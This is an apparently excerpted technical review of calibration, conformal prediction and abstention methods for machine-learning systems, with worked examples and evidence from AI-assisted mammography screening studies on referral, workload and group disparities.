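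The Brier score, which dates from 1950, responds to both calibration and how well the confidences separate right from wrong. If c_i is the confidence in output i, and y_i is 1 when that output is right and 0 when it is wrong, then:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Lower values are better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses this metric to check that its findings do not depend on the choice of ECE.

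Consider again the model that is right on 98% of 9,000 routine cases and 68% of 1,000 hard ones, so 95% overall. Three versions of it give the same answers but state different confidences:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every case | 0 | 0.048 | 0.50 |
| 98% for routine cases, 68% for hard ones | 0 | 0.039 | 0.78 |
| 95% for routine cases, 50% for hard ones | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.78 |

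The version that gives confidences of 95% and 50% is miscalibrated, but it is far more useful for finding errors than the version that always gives 95%. Developers can easily correct its miscalibration with a calibration set, whereas correcting a constant confidence still leaves every case with the same value. A developer who reports only the ECE would rank the less useful version higher.

The Brier score ranks the versions correctly, but the differences are small because errors are rare. A version that claimed 100% confidence in every output would score 0.050, only slightly worse than the 0.048 for a version that always claimed 95%. The score also combines calibration, ranking quality and accuracy in one number, so developers need to report calibration and ranking quality separately as well.

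### A confidence describes a class of cases

Suppose two perfectly calibrated versions of the model assign confidences of 95% and 68% to the same output for one of the hard cases, and the output turns out to be wrong. The error does not show that either confidence was incorrect, because each describes the accuracy of outputs across a group that includes this case. Among all 10,000 cases, 95% of outputs are right, and among the 1,000 hard cases, 68% are.

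The narrower class is more useful to the patient, but 68% is also an average, and some hard cases may be much harder than others. So "There is a 68% chance that this diagnosis is right" means that the system is right in 68% of the cases it treats alike. Checking this requires many such cases. A developer needs about 1,800 outputs to measure an accuracy of 95% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

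### The split conformal algorithm

Conformal prediction lists all the answers that remain plausible, whereas a calibrated confidence applies to a single answer. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method in the 1990s. Most applications now use split conformal prediction, which requires training the model only once.

The developer first chooses an error allowance α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage. The procedure also needs a conformal score s(x, y), a number that is higher when answer y fits input x less well. Unlike an uncertainty score, it applies to any candidate answer, including ones the model did not choose. There are four steps:

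1. Train the model on the training set, and fix the formula for the score.
2. For each of the n calibration cases, compute the score of the true answer.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error allowance, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

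For a classifier, a common score is 1 minus the softmax probability of the answer. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The prediction set then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. Three patients with the same three possible diagnoses, A, B and C, might get these sets:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.99, 0.99 | A |
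| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.80, 0.90 | A, B |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.75 | A, B, C |

The sets are usually larger when the model is less certain. However, if a model gives each of ten diagnoses a probability of only 0.10, the set is empty. Software that treats a small set as a sign of certainty would treat this uncertain output as certain, so developers have to handle empty sets separately.

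For a numerical prediction, the simplest score is the absolute error, |y − prediction|. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure and the 90th smallest error among the 99 calibration patients is 12. For a new patient with a prediction of 121, the interval is 121 ± 12, or 109 to 133.

These intervals have the same width for every patient, so they do little to distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones. If the model also estimates a standard deviation for each patient, the developer can divide each error by it. With a cut-off of 1.8 on these scaled errors, a patient with a standard deviation of 6.6 gets an interval of ±11.9, and one with a standard deviation of 10 gets ±18.

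Quantile regression offers another way to vary the width. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a score that measures how far the true value lies outside the predicted range:

s(x, y) = max(lower − y, y − upper)

The score is negative when the true value lies inside the range. If the cut-off is 3, the system widens every range by 3 on each side, so 110 to 130 becomes 107 to 133. If the cut-off is −2, the original ranges were wider than necessary, and the system narrows them by 2 on each side.

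### Why exchangeability gives the guarantee

The guarantee for a new case is:

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction holds for any model, however inaccurate, and for any number of calibration cases. The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to occur in any order. Cases drawn independently from the same population are exchangeable.

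This is enough because every order of the 99 calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. If the new case's true answer were also scored, its score would therefore be equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). That score is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. Whenever this happens, the set contains the true answer.

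The model's quality affects the size of the sets but not the coverage guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores were random numbers, the sets would be random collections of labels, large enough to contain the true label 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the method as using an existing model's predictive ability rather than solving the prediction problem again. A developer who reports coverage should also report the average size of the sets, because a system can achieve 90% coverage with sets too large to be useful.

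If the calibration set is very small, the prediction set is uninformative. With eight calibration cases and a 10% error allowance, k is 9 × 0.9 rounded up, or 9, but there are only eight scores, so the prediction set must include every possible answer. A 10% allowance needs at least nine calibration cases, and a 1% allowance needs at least 99.

Exchangeability can fail in ordinary datasets, such as 99 scans from only ten patients. Scans from the same patient resemble each other more than they resemble a new patient's, so the ranks are no longer equally likely. Distribution shift also breaks the guarantee, though weighted versions of the method can restore it for some known kinds of shift.

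The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a formula for how much long-run coverage can vary from one calibration set to another. With 99 cases, about one calibration set in 20 gives a cut-off whose long-run coverage is below 85%. With 999 cases, about one in 20 gives coverage below 88%. A hospital uses one cut-off for many patients, so it should allow for an unlucky calibration set, either by using more cases or by choosing a smaller error allowance.

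### Coverage is an average

Conformal prediction produces a separate set for each person, but it guarantees coverage only on average across people. If one case in ten is hard, and the sets contain the true answer for 95% of routine cases and 45% of hard ones, overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. This meets a 90% guarantee, even though more than half of the sets for hard cases miss the true answer.

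*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for enough of the older patients.

Coverage often falls short in the cases where a safeguard matters most. Chakraborti and colleagues write that this is more likely for kinds of people who are rare in the calibration set, or where outcomes vary more. Coverage also depends on the choice of score. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the score used for the three diagnoses gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups too little and easy groups too much.

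They recommend adaptive prediction sets to avoid this. For each calibration case, the score is the total probability of all labels from the most likely one down to the true one. If a classifier gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the true label is B, the score is 0.90. For a new input, the system adds labels from most to least likely until their total probability reaches the cut-off. Difficult inputs tend to get larger sets, and no set is empty.

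Coverage among single-label sets can also differ from overall coverage. Suppose 700 of 1,000 sets contain one label and 620 of those labels are right, while 280 of the other 300 sets contain the true answer. Coverage is 90% overall but 88.6% for the single-label sets. If a system releases single-label outputs and refers the rest to a person, the 90% guarantee does not apply to the released outputs. Narrow intervals can have the same problem, as in the experiments by Rubi and Katz.

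### The impossibility theorem

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each input separately. For every input x:

P(the set contains the true answer | input = x) ≥ 1 − α

Researchers call this conditional coverage, as opposed to average, or marginal, coverage. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage of numerical predictions for every possible distribution of data. Vovk proved a version the same year that also covers classification.

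The theorem concerns inputs that have no chance of recurring exactly, such as a detailed medical image or a list of precise measurements. Suppose a method guarantees conditional coverage of 1 − α whatever the distribution of the data. Then at almost every such input:

- For a numerical prediction, the interval is infinitely long with a probability of at least 1 − α.
- For a classification, each possible label is in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α.

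With nine categories of retinal disease and a 10% error allowance, the average set would contain at least 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 categories. A method that ignored the photograph and listed all nine categories 90% of the time and none the rest of the time would do as well.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. They take any input x and any answer y, however absurd, and change the distribution slightly so that a case has input x and answer y with a tiny probability ε. No other case has exactly this input, so under the changed distribution the right answer at x is certainly y. The method's guarantee covers every distribution, so its set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.

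But the method uses only n cases, and the chance that any of them is altered is at most nε. With 1,000 cases and an ε of one in a billion, that chance is at most one in a million. The data are almost always the same under both distributions, so the method must include y nearly as often under the original one. Since ε can be as small as we like and y can be any answer, the method must include every answer with probability at least 1 − α.

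The result applies even when the real data are simple and well behaved. A method cannot give narrow intervals on easy problems and wide ones only on strange problems, because a finite sample cannot rule out a strange problem.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee without assumptions, so a method may still have good coverage at individual inputs. If x is one of a few values that occur often, such as a blood group, developers can calibrate on the cases that share it. They can also assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Lei and Wasserman construct intervals whose conditional coverage approaches the target as the amount of data grows, if such an assumption holds.

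One compromise is to require coverage for every group above a certain size. Barber and colleagues studied this requirement for groups that make up at least 10% of the population. Ordinary intervals with 99.5% coverage would guarantee 95% coverage in each group, because even if all the errors fell in one group, the error rate there would be 0.5% / 10% = 5%. They proved that no method can do essentially better than this. With normally distributed errors, the intervals would have to be about 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. They would have to be this wide because the requirement applies to every conceivable group, even arbitrary collections of people with nothing in common.

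### Separate calibration by group

Developers can get a guarantee more easily if they define the groups in advance. They divide the calibration cases into groups, such as age bands, and compute a separate cut-off for each one. For a new patient, the system uses the cut-off from the patient's own group. The argument about ranks then applies within each group, so coverage is at least 90% in each. This is called group-wise or Mondrian conformal prediction.

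In the blood-pressure example, the cut-off might be 9 for patients under 60 and 20 for those over 60, instead of 12 for everyone. The older patients' intervals become wider because the predictions for them are less accurate.

Vovk gives fairness as one reason for controlling the error rate separately for each group. If the error rate is 10% for men and 0% for women, both may object to a stated figure of 5%. The allowed error rate can also differ between groups. Vovk's example is email, where marking a genuine message as spam usually does more harm than letting spam through.

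Calibrating each group separately means using a smaller calibration set for each. If a developer has 999 cases, about one calibration set in 20 gives a long-run coverage below 88%. Splitting the cases into 20 groups by age and sex leaves about 50 in each, and with 49 cases, about one set in 20 gives a coverage below 82%. As the number of groups grows, it becomes almost certain that some will have coverage that low.

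Developers can also group the calibration cases by their true answer. For a cancer classifier, this guarantees that at least 90% of patients with cancer have "cancer" in their set, which average coverage does not guarantee. The true answer for a new patient is unknown, so the system tests each label in turn. It compares the patient's score for "cancer" with the scores of calibration patients who had cancer, and the score for "no cancer" with the scores of those who did not.

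Rare conditions make this difficult. At the detection rate in the Dutch mammography study, a calibration set of 1,000 exams would contain about seven cancers, fewer than the nine needed for a 10% error allowance. The system would then have to include "cancer" in every woman's prediction set.

Even with plenty of data, the guarantee holds only on average within each group. It also does not extend to groups that nobody has recorded, such as the fractures that a radiologist identified as subtle only in a later review.

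### Newer relaxations

Separate cut-offs require groups that do not overlap, but a patient can be a woman, over 60 and diabetic. Dividing the calibration set by every combination soon leaves too few cases. Newer methods replace the separate groups with a weaker condition, which *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes. Let h be a function that gives a weight to each input, and let "covered" be 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 if it does not. The condition is:

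average of h(x) × (covered − (1 − α)) = 0

If h is 1 for women and 0 for men, the condition means that coverage among women is exactly 1 − α. Another function can do the same for people over 60, and another can increase smoothly with age, which prevents coverage from steadily rising or falling as patients get older. The developer chooses a family of such functions, and the method uses the whole calibration set to meet the condition for all of them at once.

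If the family included every possible function, the condition would amount to conditional coverage, which is impossible to guarantee. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) proves this equivalence for a general class of problems and uses a limited family instead. The choice of family therefore determines which people the guarantee protects. Barber and colleagues show that, for groups, how much wider the intervals become depends on how complex the collection of groups is. They suggest using groups of similar patients, since coverage for an arbitrary set of other people matters little to a patient.

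Other methods aim for approximate coverage at each input. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) lists the quantile regression score among them. This score keeps the average coverage guarantee even if the estimated percentiles are poor, and if they are accurate, coverage at individual inputs is also close to the target. Some methods instead add an assumption about the data. For example, *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites one that assumes the conformal scores come from a mixture of distributions.

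Chakraborti and colleagues regard the relaxations as progress but conclude that a general solution for individuals has still not been found. In practice, a developer can measure coverage in as many groups as the test data allow, but these tests cannot detect the remaining differences between individuals.

### Conformal risk control

Coverage measures only whether a set contains the true answer, which is too crude for some tasks. When a system outlines a tumour on a scan, almost no outline is exactly right, but one that misses 2% of the tumour is much better than one that misses 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend risk control when there are several kinds of error or when some mistakes are more serious than others.

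Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no question with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of the tumour that the outline misses. The developer needs a setting that makes outputs more cautious and never increases the loss. For the tumour, this could be the probability above which the system marks a pixel: a lower value marks more of the scan and misses less. The developer then chooses the least cautious setting for which:

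(n × average loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new case is at most α. With 99 calibration scans and a limit of 10%, the average loss on those scans must be no more than 9/99, or about 9.1%. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this allows nine misses, which gives the same cut-off as before, the 90th smallest score.

The limit is still an average over patients, so it allows a system to miss 10% of every tumour, or to outline nine tumours in ten perfectly and miss the tenth completely.

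## Deciding which outputs to withhold or refer

To decide what to do with an output, the system needs both an estimate of how likely the output is to be wrong and a rule for weighing the harm of an error against the burden of a referral.

### Chow's rule

Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, trace research on abstention to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Suppose that a wrong output costs E and a referral costs R, and that the person who receives the case always decides it correctly. If an output has probability p of being wrong, releasing it costs p × E on average and referring it costs R. The system should therefore refer the case when:

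p × E > R, or p > R / E

The scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models follows the same rule. An abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores 1 + L points less.

The rule requires an accurate estimate of the probability of error. If the threshold is 5%, and a system estimates a 3% chance of error when the true chance is 8%, it releases an output that it should refer. Sarkar and colleagues note that when a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the largest probability is the best possible score for deciding whether to release an output.

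Take again the 10,000 cases in which a model gets 2% of the 9,000 routine cases wrong and 32% of the 1,000 hard ones. Let an error cost 100 and a referral 5, so the threshold is 5/100, or 5%. Chow's rule then refers every hard case and releases every routine one:

| Policy | Referrals | Errors released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Refer everything | 10,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
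| Refer the 1,000 hard cases | 1,000 | 180 | 23,000 |
| Refer 600 hard and 400 routine cases | 1,000 | 300 | 35,000 |

The last row shows an imperfect score that labels 400 routine cases as hard and 400 hard cases as routine. Those 400 hard cases are released and produce 128 errors, while the 8,600 routine cases released produce 172. The number of referrals is the same as in the row above, but the total cost is 12,000 higher.

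Referring cases at random would save nothing here. The average case has a 5% chance of error, so a random referral costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of 5. All the savings therefore come from how well the score ranks cases.

### Errors with different costs

A missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. Let q be the probability of disease, and suppose a miss has a loss of 100, a false alarm 10 and a referral 2. The expected loss is then 100q for the output "normal" and 10(1 − q) for "disease". "Normal" has the lowest expected loss when q is below 2%, "disease" when q is above 80%, and referral in between. The system therefore refers a patient with a 5% probability of disease to a doctor, even though "normal" would be right 95% of the time.

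Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and colleagues tested a design with three such zones, as Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports. The system marks an AI result on a mammogram as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and in the uncertain zone it suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement. Average sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, was 95% with this guidance, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% with no AI. (The article's summary gives 93% for the first figure.)

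These gains may not carry over to ordinary screening. About a third of the exams that unaided readers called normal contained a cancer, so the test set must have had a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees. Specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) and AUC also did not differ significantly. Bahl wants larger reader studies.

### The curve of error against answer rate

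Costs are often hard to agree on, so developers usually start by plotting the results of every possible threshold. They sort the test cases by uncertainty score and calculate the answer rate and the error among answered cases at each threshold. Rubi and Katz credit this plot, called the risk-coverage curve, to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener.

In the example of 10,000 cases, a random score leaves the error at 5% at every answer rate. At an answer rate of 90%, the imperfect score reduces the error to 3.3%, and the score that finds every hard case reduces it to 2%. A score that identified exactly the 500 wrong outputs would reduce the error to zero at an answer rate of 95%.

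The curve usually flattens as the system withholds more. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2026) reports an accuracy of 89.7% when the system answers every case, 93.2% when it refers the most uncertain 10% and 95.1% when it refers 20%. For 1,000 patients, that means 103 errors with no referrals, about 61 after 100 referrals and about 39 after 200. The first 100 referrals therefore remove about 42 errors, and the next 100 remove about 22.

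Chow's rule applies to the next case considered for referral, so a developer who keeps referring cases until the average error looks acceptable may stop too early or too late. If the dermatologist is always right, the second hundred referrals are worthwhile when an error is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a referral (100/22).

Researchers often compare scores by the area under the curve, where lower is better. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) reports this area for a model that outlines liver tumours on scans from outside its training data. The area was 0.456 with the model's confidence as the score, 0.633 with random referral and 0.436 with a perfect ranking.

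An accurate model has a small area even if its score ranks errors badly, so the difference from a perfect ranking (0.020 here) is a better measure of the score itself. Even so, much of the improvement may come from catching errors that a simpler method would catch. In the liver study, all the improvement down to an answer rate of about 80% came from withholding 22 empty outlines, in which the model had marked no tumour. A one-line software check could have caught those. Below 80%, using the confidence score brought further improvement, and at an answer rate of 50% no complete failures remained.

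The curve also may not show which errors remain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026), a system classified images of the digestive tract under changed image resolution. Its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when it answered only for the 25% of images it was most certain about. Most of the gain came from normal images. Specificity rose from 84.5% to 98.5%, while sensitivity rose from 46.1% to only 61.1%. The system still missed 39% of the abnormal images among those it answered, so a hospital could not safely use it to clear patients despite its higher accuracy.

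### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gives exactly 5% errors on the calibration set will, by chance, give more than 5% in use about half the time. Testing many thresholds and choosing the most permissive one that meets the 5% limit makes this worse, because that threshold often met the limit by luck. Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't solve the problem, because it guarantees coverage only on average over all inputs, including those the system doesn't answer.

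Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, choose the threshold like this:

1. Run the model on labelled calibration cases, and record each output's uncertainty score and whether it was wrong.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the n cases that the system would answer and the w that it would get wrong.
3. Calculate an upper limit that the true error rate is very likely to be below.
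4. Among the thresholds whose upper limit is no higher than the target, pick the one that answers the most cases. If there are none, report that the system cannot meet the target.

A simple upper limit uses Hoeffding's inequality, where γ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low:

upper limit = w/n + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

With 30 errors in 1,000 answered cases and γ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 3.0% + 3.9% = 6.9% on the error rate. The Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives about 4.0% for the same data. The threshold therefore meets a 5% target under Clopper-Pearson but not under Hoeffding's inequality.

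Strict error targets require a lot of labelled data. Even if the system makes no errors on the calibration cases it answers, it must answer 59 of them to certify an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence, 299 for a rate below 1%, and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%.

Dong and Shinnou try K thresholds, so they divide the total accepted risk δ by K and use the result as γ for each one. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure returns either no threshold or one that meets the target. The uncertainty score doesn't have to be calibrated, but the calibration cases and future cases must be exchangeable. This assumption can fail quickly in practice. When Google's mammography system ran at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the data had shifted enough to require resetting the threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of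 AI for breast cancer screening* (2026).

Dong and Shinnou tested seven older open language models with up to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy as the score and 100 random splits of the data. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got 27.1% of a set of commonsense questions wrong. With the exact method and a target error rate of 10%, it answered 61% of the questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 39% and got 4.1% of those wrong.

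Weaker models often could not meet the stricter target of 5%. For Vicuna 13B, 86 of the 100 splits yielded no threshold. In the other 14, the average error on the test questions was 5.5%, above the target. The guarantee allows this, because a split with no threshold counts as a success. A certificate that a developer obtains only after repeated attempts is weaker evidence than it appears. The experiments also skipped the division by K, so the proof does not strictly cover them.

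### Learning to defer

Chow's rule in its simplest form assumes that the person is always right. If the model is wrong about a case with probability m and the person with probability h, the system should refer the case when:

(m − h) × E > R

Suppose the 1,000 hard cases consist of 500 blurred scans and 500 scans of a rare disease, and the model is wrong on about 32% of each kind. A specialist is wrong on about 30% of the blurred scans, because the blur hides information from everyone, but on only 4% of the rare-disease scans. Releasing the model's answer gives an average loss of 32 for either kind. Referral gives an average loss of 5 + 30 = 35 for a blurred scan and 5 + 4 = 9 for a rare-disease scan. A system that refers cases based only on the model's uncertainty refers both kinds, which adds an average loss of 3 for each blurred scan.

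Learning to defer means training the system to make this comparison. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes such methods as learning to abstain on examples that human experts are more likely to get right. The training data must therefore include people's decisions as well as the correct answers. Few datasets have both, and a model of how one group of radiologists decides may not fit the radiologists who replace them. People may also judge a case differently when they know the system withheld an answer.

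Referring some cases to a person can produce better results than either the AI or the person alone only if the two make different mistakes. AI and radiologists seem to do so in breast screening. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports a retrospective study of decision referral, in which AI handles the exams it is confident about and radiologists handle the rest. AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, the average radiologist had 87.2% and 93.4%, and the combination had 89.8% and 94.4%. The system had no explicit model of the radiologists' errors, so a good uncertainty score may provide much of the benefit of learning to defer.

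### The Dutch mammography study

The study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues shows how a developer can choose thresholds without assigning numerical weights to errors. The data covered 15,522 women screened in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 found between screenings. Using half of the women, the researchers looked for a threshold for the probability of malignancy and another for uncertainty. They wanted the pair that sent the fewest exams to radiologists while detecting at least as many cancers as double reading, with no more recalls.

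On the other half, AI alone decided the 38% of exams that it was certain about. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the study, compares this with two simpler strategies:

| Strategy | Exams read by radiologists | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers detected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI decides everything | 0% | 52.8 | similar |
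| Radiologists read the highest AI scores | 91.1% | similar | similar |
| Radiologists read the uncertain exams | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |

AI alone could match the radiologists' detection rate only by recalling more than twice as many women. Sorting exams using only the probability of malignancy reduced the reading workload by less than 9%, so most of the benefit came from adding the uncertainty score.

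The researchers tried eight uncertainty scores, and three met the requirements. The best was the entropy of the average probability of malignancy for the most suspicious region. Scores that were simpler to compute did at least as well as those that required more computation.

Cancer was slightly more common in the exams the AI was certain about (9.8 per 1,000) than in the uncertain ones (8.6 per 1,000), so the AI wasn't simply certain about the healthy exams. It also separated cancer from non-cancer much better on the certain exams, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.87. At the same specificity as the radiologists, its sensitivity on the certain exams was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only about 77 cancers in that group, the test could easily have missed a real difference. On the uncertain exams, the AI's sensitivity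 was lower than the radiologists', which is what a good referral rule should produce.

The overall result is also imprecise. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* gives 95% confidence intervals of 21.6 to 25.5 recalls and 5.5 to 7.7 detected cancers per 1,000, though it prints these rates as percentages. The strategy also released one known cancer, the early one in the 52-year-old woman, after the AI predicted with certainty that she had no cancer.

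Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that retrospective studies cannot show what would have happened to women whom only the AI would have recalled, because those women had no further tests at the time. The Dutch study was retrospective, and its researchers also could not observe how radiologists behave when the easier exams disappear from their worklist. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, and the uncertainty score covered only the classification of suspicious regions, not the step that finds them. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably differ in the US, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

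### Prospective evidence

Several prospective studies have tested related strategies on women attending screening. In the German PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists still read every exam, including the 56.7% that the AI tagged as normal. The AI also had a "safety net", which alerted radiologists when they were about to clear an exam that the AI had rated highly suspicious.

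With AI support, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI, and they used it more often on exams that it had tagged as normal. The researchers adjusted for this, and a placebo analysis suggested that the adjustment worked. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Vara, which makes the system.

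PRAIM also indicates how many cancers would be missed if no radiologist read the exams that the AI tagged normal. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 exams tagged normal, or about one in 7,700. In the control group, where neither radiologist saw the tags, they found 25 among 107,164, or about one in 4,300. The groups may have differed in other ways, but some radiologists may have looked less carefully at exams with a "normal" tag. If so, the count of 20 is too low. In a simulation where nobody read the exams tagged normal, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group and the recall rate 15.0% lower.

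A Spanish trial went further and let AI classify low-risk exams as normal without any radiologist, while two radiologists read the others with AI support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports the trial's results from 31,301 women, published in March 2026. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the cancer detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But the recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer detected.

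A detection rate counts only the cancers that screening finds, so interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are better evidence of what a strategy misses. The strongest data on them come from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The AI sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, which reduced reading by 44%. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

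All three studies sorted exams by the AI's suspicion score. None tested a separate uncertainty score like Verboom's. Recalls rose in the only study that removed radiologists from some exams. The prospective results make it more plausible that AI can safely take over part of the reading, but they don't yet confirm the Dutch result.

### Workload and delay

Removing 38% of the exams removes less than 38% of the work, because the exams that are easy for AI are also quicker for people to read. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on exams tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. The exams tagged normal made up 59% of the AI group but only about 46% of the reading time.

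Some referrals have nothing to do with uncertainty. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that in a study at NHS Grampian in Scotland, the AI left 10.4% of the exams it received unread because they met its exclusion criteria. A computer error kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching the AI. People have to read these exams too, so a hospital that plans staffing from an answer rate measured only on suitable inputs will underestimate the staff it needs.

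Referral also takes time. If reviewers can handle 100 cases a day and the system refers 110, the backlog after 30 days is 300 cases, and a new case waits three days. The loss assigned to referral in Chow's rule should include the harm of that wait, so the right threshold depends on the length of the queue. Where staff are scarce, this loss is already high. In November 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomed EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening that was about to recruit, but warned that it would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists to cut patient delays.

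A hospital with a fixed number of reviewers can set the threshold by capacity and refer as many of the most uncertain cases as the reviewers can handle. But the error among the cases the system answers then depends on staffing. The hospital should calculate that error before using the system, because it may have too few reviewers to do so safely.

### Unequal referral and unequal errors

Referrals are rarely spread evenly across patients. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain AI score. In the liver study, half of the cases withheld at an answer rate of 70% had tumours smaller than about 1.9 millilitres. Whether this is a disadvantage depends on what referral involves. The Dutch women would still have had two radiologists read their images, as they do now, but if referral meant a longer wait, the same women would be delayed repeatedly.

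Abstention can also widen differences in accuracy between groups. Jones and colleagues studied five datasets in which models rely on misleading clues. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays, where a chest tube can mislead a model as it did with collapsed lungs.

When the models abstained on uncertain cases, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy did not always benefit. On a dataset of sentence pairs, this group improved more slowly than the others. Answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between the two grew from 12 to 20 points. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On the X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

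To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each output a margin, which is the model's confidence if the output is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. (On their scale for two-way decisions, a 50% probability counts as 0 and an 88% probability as 1.) Raising the threshold removes the outputs with margins closest to zero, and accuracy then depends on how many confident right and confident wrong outputs are left. Suppose the margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 1, 0.25 and −0.25. With a threshold of 1, the results are:

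| Average margin | Accuracy if all answered | Answer rate | Accuracy among answered | Wrong outputs released per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% | 23 (from 159) |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% | 106 (from 401) |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% | 227 (from 599) |

The gap between the top two groups grows from 24 to 27 points, and accuracy in the bottom group falls. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions including this one, abstention raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

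The last column is more encouraging because every group in this example receives fewer wrong outputs than before. Withholding outputs can never increase the number of wrong ones released. But the benefit is very uneven. The middle group receives 2.5 times as many wrong outputs as the top group before withholding, and 4.6 times as many after. A doctor who has learned to trust released outputs would also be misled most often about patients in the bottom group.

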